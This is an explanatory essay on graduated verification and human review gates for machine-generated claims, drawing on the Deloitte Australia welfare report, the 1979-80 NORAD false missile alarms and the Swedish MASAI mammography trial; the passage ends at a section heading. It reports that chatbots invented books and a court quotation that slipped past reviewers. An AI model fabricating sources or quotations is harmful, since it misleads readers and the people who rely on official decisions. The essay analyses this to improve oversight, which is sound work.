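# Graduated verification and human gates for machine-generated claims in decision chains

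## What a human gate does in a decision chain

Graduated verification means checking some classes of claim more than others before people act on them. Courts, hospitals, police forces, software projects and military commands all act on machine-generated claims, often more than their staff can fully examine, and a false claim can look exactly like a true one. Under graduated verification, most of the checking goes where a mistake would do the most harm. A human gate is a point before a hard-to-undo step where a person decides whether to stop a claim.

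A decision chain can have human gates and still let false claims through. This happened in Australia in 2025, and readers can trace the claims from one desk to the next in the released correspondence.

### The Deloitte Australia report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte, for A$440,000, to compare the Targeted Compliance Framework with the legislation and policy behind it. The framework is the set of rules and software that impose automated penalties on welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* examined whether the agencies had acted lawfully when they used automated processes to cancel job seekers' income support.

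Deloitte's team used generative AI to analyse the computer code. The firm first wrote a proposal setting out the tools, risks and safeguards, and the department assessed it before agreeing to a ChatGPT-based set of tools on its own cloud account. In a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance later released, Deloitte explained that just before delivery the team had also used chatbots for two "publishing related tasks". This use did not go through such a process. The chatbots were used to complete and format the citations and to shorten a summary of *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading court case on robo-debt, the government's automated scheme for raising welfare debts. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

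The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations then reviewed the draft itself. Emails it released show that an official sent Deloitte a list of "initial formatting issues" on 1 July 2025, most of them broken links in eleven footnotes. The email's timetable gave the department until the next day to comment and Deloitte one more day to fix the formatting and remove the draft watermark, with delivery on 4 July. Judging by the footnote numbers, all eleven links belonged to sources that exist. The invented books and articles had no links, and they passed the review.

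The department published the report that month. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University and worked for neither party, caught the errors. He came across a book attributed to a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford, and knew at once that something was wrong, because he had never heard of it and it sounded preposterous to him. He found up to 20 errors, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025), and alerted the press.

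On 22 August a journalist asked the department about four sources. Crawford had confirmed that she had not written either of the two books attributed to her. Deloitte replied the same day that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list and did not affect the substance, and it offered replacement sources. The report had cited one nonexistent Crawford book six times, with six different sets of page numbers. Deloitte proposed citing the same real chapter, by Crawford and two co-authors, in all six places without changing the text.

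Five days later the journalist wrote again, and Deloitte's assurance about the substance no longer held. The body of the report, which examined whether a government system followed the law, quoted a judge in *Amato* at paragraphs 25 and 26. The court's orders contain neither the quotation nor any paragraphs with those numbers, and the case number in the citation belonged to an unrelated migration case.

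Letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released show that a deputy secretary complained on 8 September that Deloitte had never told the department that AI had caused the errors, and demanded repayment of the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte sent a corrected report on 26 September. In its covering letter, the firm noted that it had added a disclosure about the AI tools used for code analysis, as agreed with the department, but mentioned no disclosure about the citation work. In a letter dated 14 October (Deloitte, 2025), the firm's chief executive apologised and conceded that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". By December the partner responsible was leaving the firm and the Department of Finance had written to every agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year, according to amediadragon's *Deloitte partner exits over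 AI error-riddled report* (2025), which reproduces an Australian Financial Review article. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that the finance department was also reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations relied on the report. In a statement quoted by Region, its secretary, Natalie James, cited the review as part of the work to ensure that welfare decisions were lawful. The department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page adds that officials had begun to act on the review's urgent findings. Deloitte and the department both maintain that the recommendations stand, and none of the released papers links a wrong welfare decision to a false footnote. The damage on record is to money, reputations and confidence in the review. HRD reported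 that Deloitte told officials it had checked the corrected version without AI, but the department replaced that version with a further correction in February 2026.

### Claims, tiers and holds

A *machine assertion* is a machine-produced statement that someone may act on as if it were true. The shortened case summary and each completed citation were machine assertions. A *decision chain* is a series of steps in which one step takes the output of another as a premise. Here the chatbot's text went into Deloitte's draft, the draft became a published report, and the report gave the secretary a reason to reassure the public.

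A *tier* is a class of claims that all receive the same amount of checking, and a *sorting rule* assigns each claim to a tier. Deloitte and the department in effect used a sorting rule based on the kind of task. AI work on code went through a risk assessment, and AI work on citations went through ordinary proofreading. If they had sorted by the consequences of a claim being false, the quotation from the judge would have gone into a stricter tier than the page numbers of a fact sheet.

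A *human gate* stops a claim until a person, the *reviewer*, decides to let it through. Deloitte's internal review and the department's comments were both human gates. A reviewer can accept a claim, reject it, or place a *hold* on it, which makes the chain wait. The July timetable left no time for a hold. It set out who would do what on each of three days, ending with delivery.

Some of the work at a gate can be done by a *mechanical check*, a test that needs no judgement. Looking up titles in a library catalogue is one example, and would have been enough to expose the Crawford books. After the press queries, officials went through the footnotes one by one in a spreadsheet and marked dozens for review, many for trivial faults such as a wrong date or a misspelt name. The spreadsheet has columns for whether each source exists and where to find it, but none for whether the source supports the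 sentence that cites it. The journalist had raised that problem about a real article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney, which the report cited under a wrong title. In the journalist's view, the article argued against the kind of system that Deloitte had used it to defend. Deloitte called the objection misguided. A mechanical check cannot settle that dispute because somebody has to read the article.

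### Why fluent text is harder to check

The title was the clue that the book was invented, because it suggested a subject outside Crawford's expertise. Rudge knew the field well enough to notice this, but a less knowledgeable reader would have seen a real professor's name, a real publisher, a year and page numbers.

People usually judge a claim they cannot verify directly by its *cues*, the visible signs that tend to go with truth or error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of oversight partly on this idea, which goes back to Egon Brunswik's "lens model". A cue helps only as long as it varies with what it stands for. When a person wrote a report without doing the work, the gaps tended to show in clumsy phrasing, vague references or a missing page number, because supplying the detail took nearly as much effort as finding the source. A language model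 produces the detail just as easily whether or not a source exists, so polish no longer indicates whether the work was done. This argument rests on how cues function, and experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect in practice.

Some traces of machine generation survive in the Deloitte footnotes. Two web addresses ended in stray repeats of a site's name joined by plus signs and numbers, which look like leftovers from a chatbot's link buttons. The officials' spreadsheet correctly marked one of those footnotes as accurate because its source was real, so the trace did not mean the footnote was false.

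### What one gate does to a thousand claims

Three rates describe how well a gate works. The *catch rate* is the share of false claims that the gate stops. The *false rejection rate* is the share of true claims that it stops. The *residual error* is the share of false claims among the claims that pass.

Suppose that 1,000 claims arrive and 50 of them are false. The reviewer catches 60% of the false ones and wrongly rejects 3% of the true ones. These numbers are an illustration and do not come from any particular office. The reviewer stops 30 false claims and lets 20 through. Of the 950 true claims, 28.5 on average fail and 921.5 pass. The residual error is therefore 20 out of 941.5, or about 2.1%. If *f* is the share of false claims on arrival, *c* the catch rate and *r* the false rejection rate, the general formula is

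residual error = *f*(1 − *c*) / [*f*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *r*)].

The gate cuts the error rate from 5% to 2.1%, which is useful but still lets 20 false claims through. The rejected claims include 30 false ones and 28.5 true ones, so almost half of what the reviewer rejects is good information. This is the practical reason to hold rejected claims rather than discard them. The proportions also depend on how many of the incoming claims are false. If only 10 of the 1,000 were false, the same reviewer would stop 6 of them and nearly 30 true ones, and colleagues would soon learn to ignore the reviewer's objections.

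An obvious remedy is to add a second reviewer to check the claims the first has passed. If the two err independently, the second also catches 60% of the 20 remaining false claims, and 8 get through. If they tend to miss the same things, the second might catch only a fifth of the 20, and 16 would get through. The table assumes that the second reviewer wrongly rejects 3% of the remaining true claims in either case.

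| Arrangement | False claims that pass | True claims rejected | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 | 28.5 | 2.1% |
| Two reviewers, independent errors | 8 | 56.1 | 0.9% |
| Two reviewers, shared blind spots | 16 | 56.1 | 1.8% |

When the reviewers share blind spots, the second one stops 4 more false claims and about 28 more true ones, or roughly seven true claims for each false one. A second reviewer takes the same work in both arrangements, and most of the benefit depends on whether the reviewers fail for different reasons. The same holds for evidence. *Independent evidence* is evidence whose errors have a different cause from the errors of the claim it supports. A library catalogue is independent of a chatbot's citation, but a second reading of the same footnote is not independent of the first if both readers judge it by its appearance.

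Running the same model twice does not provide two independent checks either. *meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) describes a ten-stage pipeline in which a language model drafts systematic reviews of medical studies, with a human decision at five points. The model screens each study twice, and the paper states that agreement between the passes measures the stability of the model's decisions and cannot replace two independent human screeners. The human reviewer at this stage resolves disagreements between the passes, so a relevant study that both passes wrongly exclude is not flagged for review.

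### Ten steps in a row

Errors also accumulate along a chain. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Lin and Yeh give this figure for their own pipeline but argue that it substantially overstates the problem. People at the gates correct some errors. Other errors do not spread. For example, a study dropped by mistake is missing from the analysis but does not corrupt the figures from the other studies. Some stages also run on conventional statistical software, which does not add language-model errors.

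Their objections are reasonable, but they have no validation data and leave open whether the human gates make the pipeline more or less accurate. Without the assumption that steps fail independently, an average reliability of 95% per step means only that all ten steps succeed in between 50% and 95% of runs. The rate is 50% if no two steps ever fail in the same run and 95% if the steps always fail together, so 60% is near the pessimistic end. That figure is also a stricter measure than most users need, because a chain can contain a wrong step and still reach a sound conclusion. Deloitte in effect defended its recommendations this way.

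Real chains can be worse than the sum suggests because errors become harder to see as they travel. Consider a gate that catches 60% of the runs that have gone wrong, with a team that repairs each one. The gate raises the share of fully correct runs from 60% to about 70% if placed after step five, and to about 84% if placed after step ten, because by then there are more errors to catch. That comparison favours a late gate only if the reviewer at the end can see as much as the reviewer in the middle. By the time the Australian secretary cited the assurance review in public, the footnotes were no longer visible, so a reader of her statement had nothing to look up. A late gate is also no use if the chain has already done something irreversible, such as stopping a payment. The best place for a gate is where the evidence is still attached and the harm has not yet happened, but in some chains no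 single point meets both conditions.

### When a reviewer can do the job

The catch rate in the arithmetic is an assumption. Whether a person at a gate achieves 60%, or catches anything at all, depends on the position the organisation has put them in. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes that oversight is effective only if the person meets four conditions.

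- **Causal power.** The person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that everybody ignores by default.
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to choose an action that reduces it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
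- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk, and no conflicting interest outweighs that wish.

They observe that the first three together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, so effectiveness is responsibility plus the right intentions. An organisation that names a reviewer but withholds the time or information needed to do the job therefore cannot fairly blame the reviewer for what gets through.

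The conditions can also conflict. Having to explain decisions may make a reviewer more careful, but if only overriding the machine requires a written report, the reviewer has a reason to let doubtful output pass. Time pressure reduces both knowledge and power, since a person with seconds to respond may neither understand the warning nor reach the button. A long run of correct output encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

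Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that the definition has limits. Words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" are deliberately vague, because a person overseeing a factory robot needs different powers from one overseeing a university admissions tool. The definition also leaves open how much effectiveness is enough. Some critics they cite doubt human oversight altogether, because there is little evidence that people and machines together reliably decide better than either alone. Sterz and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Their conditions help identify why a gate failed, but they do not predict that one will work.

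In the Australian case the reason is fairly clear. The officials who read the draft could ask for more time, but they did not know that a chatbot had completed the citations, and they treated the footnotes as a formatting matter. Rudge had the knowledge but no power over publication, which had already happened, so he went to a newspaper. Deloitte's reviewers were nominally in the best position, with training in the limits of AI and access to the source list. But they also belonged to the firm that had to deliver on 4 July, the kind of role conflict that Sterz and colleagues list among the obstacles. The released letters do not show how much this conflict influenced them.

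Gaube and colleagues turn these conditions into practical questions for people who design a gate. They treat monitoring as a *signal detection task*, in which the reviewer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to intervene. Monitoring requires that the relevant information be available and that the reviewer notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervention also requires that the reviewer have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and that the action be feasible without taking too much time or money. For the officials with the July draft, monitoring failed at the first precondition because nobody had told them about the AI. Checking the same information more carefully would have found more broken links.

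Signal detection theory also explains why telling reviewers to be stricter is a weak remedy. In the standard version, every claim arouses some suspicion, false claims arouse more on average, and the reviewer rejects any claim whose suspicion exceeds a threshold. Suspicion levels for true and false claims follow overlapping bell curves of equal width. The reviewer from the earlier example, with a catch rate of 60% and a false rejection rate of 3%, can catch 80% of false claims by lowering the threshold. On these assumptions, the false rejection rate rises to about 10%, and the reviewer rejects about 93 true claims instead of 28.5. To catch more false claims without rejecting more true ones, the reviewer needs better cues or more expertise, which would move the curves apart. Whether lowering the threshold is worthwhile depends on the relative harm of the two kinds of mistake.

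A reviewer who handles one claim at a time is also badly placed to see patterns across many. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for recurring faults and changes the system, and from compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. The Department of Finance was exercising compliance oversight in October 2025 when it asked Deloitte how the firm knew that similar errors did not "remain undetected elsewhere". A gate's own records are not enough to answer that question, because a false claim that got through is recorded as passed, like the true ones, until somebody checks it again by other means.

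## Missile warning: independent sensors and escalating conferences

American officers watching for Soviet missiles around 1980 could check a computer's warning against sensors that worked on different physical principles, whereas the officials who read Deloitte's draft judged the footnotes by what was on the page. As an alarm became more serious, people of higher rank examined it and the armed forces increased their readiness.

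The Senate Armed Services Committee ordered an inquiry after two false alarms in June 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes four command posts. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a US-Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, collected data from every warning sensor and judged whether an attack was under way. It sent its results to the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers, to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and to an alternate centre in Maryland.

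### The conference ladder

When a sensor picked up a possible launch, duty officers at the command posts compared their data in a conference call. NORAD's command director also contacted the sensor sites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat to North America, a second kind of conference brought in more senior officers, and a third would have brought in the president.

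| Conference | Who took part | What it could set in motion | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | NORAD's judgement of whether a threat existed | 3,703 routine, 147 on possible threats |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Steps to help forces survive, such as launching airborne command posts | 4 |
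| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | A decision on how to respond | 0 |

NORAD also rated its confidence in each warning. Under White House procedures from February 1977, a medium or high rating moved a threat assessment conference straight to the top level. The National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, has published the procedures.

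The counts in the table come from Hart and Goldwater and average about seven display conferences a day. The satellites had to be sensitive enough to miss no launch, so they also picked up other sources of heat in the atmosphere and on the ground. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), lists five threat assessment conferences instead of four. The extra one is dated 6 June 1980, but a White House memorandum written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that the alarm stayed below that level. The GAO report also attributes the March 1980 alarm to the same radar it lists as the cause of an October 1979 alarm, so Hart and Goldwater's count of four is safer.

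SAC did not have to wait for any of these conferences. Its duty officer had orders to send bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft on any indication of attack, because the aircraft would have only minutes to escape. Hart and Goldwater defend this as a modest step, since crews who have started their engines can shut them down. Sending the bombers on to their targets required many more steps under senior civilian and military control. The regime therefore required more evidence for actions that were harder to undo.

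### Two kinds of sensor

Infrared satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars tracked the missile itself. The military calls this combination *dual phenomenology*. Hart and Goldwater describe it as an important cross-check on ambiguous data but mention no fixed rule requiring both kinds of sensor to agree.

The cross-check is useful because the sensors produce different false alarms. A hot spot on the ground can look like a rocket motor to a satellite but gives a radar nothing to track. Radars can report objects that have no burning motor for a satellite to detect. In 1960 one in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), and in October 1979 one on the American west coast reported a rocket body falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile.

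A rough calculation shows how much this difference matters. Suppose that satellites caused all 147 of the possible threats in those 18 months and that officers took seven minutes to dismiss each one, as they did in June 1978 with an alarm that Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, traces to a computer mistake in a radar system. Doubtful satellite detections would then have filled about 17 hours in total. A radar error at a random moment would have had roughly a 1 in 770 chance of falling within those hours, and it would also have had to match the satellite's report in place and direction.

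Agreement between the sensors can confirm that somebody has launched a missile, but not where it is headed. On 15 March 1980 Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. The possible landing points for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, and officers convened a threat assessment conference, as Odom (1980) reported to the White House in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*.

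The two most alarming displays of the period originated downstream of the sensors, in the computers that processed and distributed their data. A second sensor could expose an error there only if its data reached people without passing through those computers. Some sensors, namely the satellites and the newer PAVE PAWS coastal radars, sent data directly to all four command posts, so officers could compare the raw reports with the version from NORAD's computers.

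### Exercise data on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass attack with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. A test scenario had entered the live system, which automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the event to President Carter in a memorandum attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). William Odom was military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski.

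By Brown's account, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed contradictions within a minute. The satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected nothing from submarines, though both systems were working. The Pentagon's operations officer called a threat assessment conference, which judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. A later summary by the National Security Archive puts the time at eight minutes and the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400.

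Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president aboard. Brown told Carter in a memorandum that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says that missile crews went to their highest alert and that bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown wrote much closer to the event, but he was also defending his department.

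The National Security Archive quotes a more frightening version from the memoirs of Robert Gates, later defense secretary, who heard it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning and told him that about 250 missiles were on their way. In a second call, Odom put the number at 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning the president when Odom called a third time to report that other warning systems showed no launches. If this second-hand account is accurate, Brzezinski heard the number of missiles well before he heard the doubts that officers had formed in the first minute.

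NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, NORAD got a separate test facility, which GAO said cost $16 million. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the precise failure.

### A faulty chip, May and June 1980

NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were open. The filler had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May 1980, a faulty 46-cent integrated circuit began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

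The first sign came on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the alternate centre's screen showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed many more. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, gives the number as 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but still sent its crews to start their engines. The screen cleared, and the crews shut the engines down and stayed aboard. Then 2,020 land-based missiles appeared. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 submarine missiles, and the duty officer called a display conference. Soon afterwards the count changed to 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had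 supposedly landed.

Air Force staff told the Senate investigators that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and the numbers differed between posts.

The Pentagon duty officer nevertheless called a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater say this was meant to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But calling one also set preparations in motion. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack, and it stayed in the air for hours. The threat assessment conference ended 18 minutes after the display conference began, according to NORAD's timeline, published as the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*. The officers seem to have had no procedure for declaring that the machine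 was broken, so they used one meant for a possible attack.

NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the fault returned on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. Technicians had installed a software trap to stop false messages, but it did not work. SAC's crews started their engines for the second time in four days. The Pentagon called a display conference two minutes after the first false display, NORAD immediately reported no confidence in the data, and the alarm did not escalate further. SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes.

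The repairs added mechanical checks and a human gate. NORAD changed the filler so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and added software to compare each outgoing message with the data behind it. GAO adds that NORAD's commander in chief now had to release every outgoing warning. SAC also changed its rule so that its duty officer would no longer send out crews until NORAD expressed medium or high confidence or data directly from the sensors showed an attack.

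### Minutes to decide

A gate can hold a doubtful claim only if the decision can wait. Hart and Goldwater put the flight time of an intercontinental missile at about 30 minutes. A submarine-launched missile could arrive much sooner and destroy some of the sensors and command posts that officers would need to assess the rest of the attack.

On 3 October 1979, one of three west coast radars indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, describes picking up the phone at 4 a.m. and wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and Brown but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom observed that he could have put the president on the line instantly,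 but the president would have had only the same uncertain data.

Waiting resolved that alarm because the supposed attack was a single missile heading for the sea. If the predicted impact time passes without an impact, that is excellent evidence that the warning was false, but in a real attack on the command posts, waiting until then would be too late.

Radar confirmation takes time even when every instrument works. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that radar can detect an intercontinental warhead only after the warhead rises above the horizon. According to the National Security Archive, American satellites provide 25 to 30 minutes of warning and the older northern radars about 15. The absence of a radar track in the first 10 to 15 minutes is therefore not evidence against a satellite's report of an intercontinental launch.

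On 26 September 1983, Soviet Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Oko satellite warning centre near Moscow when the system indicated that several American Minuteman missiles had taken off (UPI, 2019). The number is usually given as five. Petrov reported a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with so few missiles and that he did not trust the new system. The usual explanation for the alarm is that sunlight reflected from high clouds looked like rocket motors to the satellites.

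Soviet ground radars could not yet have seen real warheads, so an empty radar screen would have given Petrov little evidence of a false alarm. He had to judge whether the warning was plausible, which depended on a theory of how the United States would attack. The theory was reasonable but not certain. In those years Soviet planners feared a *decapitating strike*, an attack on the political leadership and central control systems to prevent retaliation, which could have begun with few missiles.

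### Did the regime work?

Brown told Carter in 1979 that the system had "worked as designed" because separate warning paths had given people the basis for correct decisions. Hart and Goldwater similarly concluded that in June 1980 the electronics had produced false information, but people had recognised it and nobody had done anything irrevocable.

The political scientist Scott Sagan disputes this in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He draws on the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex and tightly connected systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody planned for. He argues that redundancy can add to the danger, because each backup brings new parts and connections that can fail, and a backup that covers for a broken part can hide the fault. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he also complained that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape for failures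 of design and organisation.

The events of June 1980 support him on hidden faults. The filler message was a safety check, and it carried the false warnings. NORAD's screen received its data by another route, so it never showed the false missiles. That separation helped NORAD recognise the alarm as false, but it also prevented NORAD from seeing the errors it was producing. Until then NORAD had kept no record of false data from its computers and communications equipment, although its spokesmen thought such errors might occur two or three times a year.

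Sagan also argues that luck played a part, because the alarms might have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* likewise credits low tension in November 1979 with making people sceptical from the start. An overlap with a test was plausible, since the Soviet training launches of March 1980 came less than three months before the chip failed.

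Defenders can reply that Sagan's scenarios require a second thing to go wrong, and that the remaining checks would still have applied. If a few test missiles had been launched, the satellites would have detected only a few launches, while the screens showed 200 or 2,020. Calm relations also cannot explain Petrov's decision, because it came less than four weeks after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. An opinion piece on the defence site Warrior Maven calls claims of a near miss "greatly exaggerated" and stresses that no missile attack conference has ever taken place. But GAO told Congress in 1985 testimony that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

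The clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A regime that let through half of all serious false alarms would still stop four in a row one time in sixteen. The 147 display conferences on possible threats are better evidence, but a regime that let through 2% of such alarms would still have about a one in twenty chance of stopping them all. Both calculations assume the alarms were alike and independent, which they were not. Sagan seems right that the warning paths concealed a fault, and his opponents seem right that the same paths exposed the false attack. The record is too short to show how likely the regime was to stop the next false alarm.

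People made every decision in June 1980, but the fault still sent crews to their bombers twice. Later promises about artificial intelligence focus on the decision. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but their statement sets no standard for how computers process a warning before a person sees it.

These cases cannot show whether the officers would have recognised a real attack. Every warning of an attack in the record was false, so someone who dismissed all of them without looking would have the same perfect score. The record therefore contains evidence about the catch rate from the earlier arithmetic, but none about the false rejection rate. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that followed stray and erroneous data. Brown worried that repeated false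 alarms would lead people to ignore a true one. SAC's new rule made another needless scramble less likely, but in a real attack it could have delayed the crews by some of the minutes that the old rule was meant to save.

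## Breast screening: a risk score sets the number of readers

The officers at NORAD and SAC never faced a real attack, so nobody could count how many they would have missed. In breast screening, about seven women in every thousand have cancer, and many of the cancers radiologists overlook are diagnosed within two years. A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used those later diagnoses to test a rule for assigning radiologists. Software estimated the cancer risk from each *mammogram*, an X-ray of the breast, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two would read it.

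Sweden invites women between 40 and 74 to screening, most of them every 18 months to two years. Two radiologists usually read each mammogram, and if they find something suspicious enough, they *recall* the woman for further tests. European guidelines recommend the second reader because a single reader misses more cancers. Double reading takes a lot of radiologists' time. In the half of the trial that kept ordinary double reading, radiologists made 109,692 readings and found 262 cancers, or one for every 419 readings. Breast radiologists are also scarce, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

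### The sorting rule

The software, Transpara from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a 10, which the planners expected to be about a tenth of the total. The readers saw the score and the software's marks on suspicious calcium deposits and masses. They made every decision about recall, but they were to recall the 1% of women with the highest risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Region Skåne, the regional authority responsible for the trial, set out these rules in the trial's public registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021).

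A person therefore looked at every image. The machine's score still had consequences, because an image scored 9 instead of 10 did not get a second radiologist.

The Deloitte case suggested sorting claims by the harm they would do if false. That doesn't help rank mammograms, because a missed cancer is serious in any of them. The trial instead sorted them by the probability of cancer. This works only if the software puts most of the cancers in the small high-risk group, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) gives some idea of how well it does. In that study of past mammograms, version 1.7 of the software, the version used in MASAI, gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening.

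Suppose that a tenth of mammograms score 10 and that screening finds five cancers per thousand women. Among a thousand women, the 100 mammograms that score 10 would contain about 4.4 of those cancers, or one in 23. The other 900 would contain about 0.6, or one in 1,400. Suppose also that a fifth of the cancers in each group are caught only by the second reader, a figure chosen only for illustration. Catching one such cancer would take about 115 second readings in the high-scoring group and about 7,000 in the other.

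This calculation overstates the software's performance because it covers only cancers that radiologists found. The same version gave a score of 10 to only 45% of the cancers that screening had missed, so more than half of them would have gone to the tier with one reader.

### Counting the cancers that got through

When a radiologist misses a cancer, the clinic's records show a normal mammogram. The error becomes visible if a doctor later diagnoses an *interval cancer*, one that screening did not detect and that appears before the next round. For women at their last scheduled screening, the trial counted diagnoses within two years. A symptom usually leads to the diagnosis, so researchers can learn of the missed cancer without relying on the original readers or auditing a sample of old images. Interval cancers are also the most important to catch, since they tend to be more aggressive than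 cancers found at screening.

Interval cancers are an imperfect count of reading errors. Some were not visible on the earlier mammogram. A Swiss review, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, found no abnormality in 68.9% of the earlier mammograms even in hindsight and classed 31.1% of the cancers as potentially missed. Those shares depend heavily on how much the reviewers know when they re-examine the images. The count also leaves out some errors, because a slow-growing cancer that a radiologist misses may cause no symptoms until the next screening round, when it counts as a success for screening. Random assignment deals with the first problem, because both arms of a trial should have about the same number of invisible cancers, but not with the second.

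Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden and analysed all but 19. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the results at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the follow-up.

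| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44%, and the detection rate rose by 29%. *Sensitivity*, the catch rate in the earlier arithmetic, is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers. *Specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom the readers did not recall. The false rejection rate, the share of these women whom the readers did recall, was 1.5% in both arms.

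The main question was whether removing most second readings would cause more cancers to be missed. MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, in which researchers try to show that a new method is at worst slightly poorer than the old one. They decided in advance that the new regime would succeed if its interval cancer rate was no more than 20% higher than the control arm's. At the control arm's rate, that margin allows about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women, a risk the researchers were prepared to accept to reduce the reading workload.

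The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so the trial met its goal, but it did not show that the software prevents interval cancers. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, and if the two regimes were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about four times in ten. The AI-supported arm had 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women, and The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a confidence interval from 70 fewer to 28 more. Lund University announced the result with the words "Fewer missed cancer cases", which correctly describes 82 interval cancers against 93 but suggests a firmer finding than the trial made.

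### Sixty-five extra cancers

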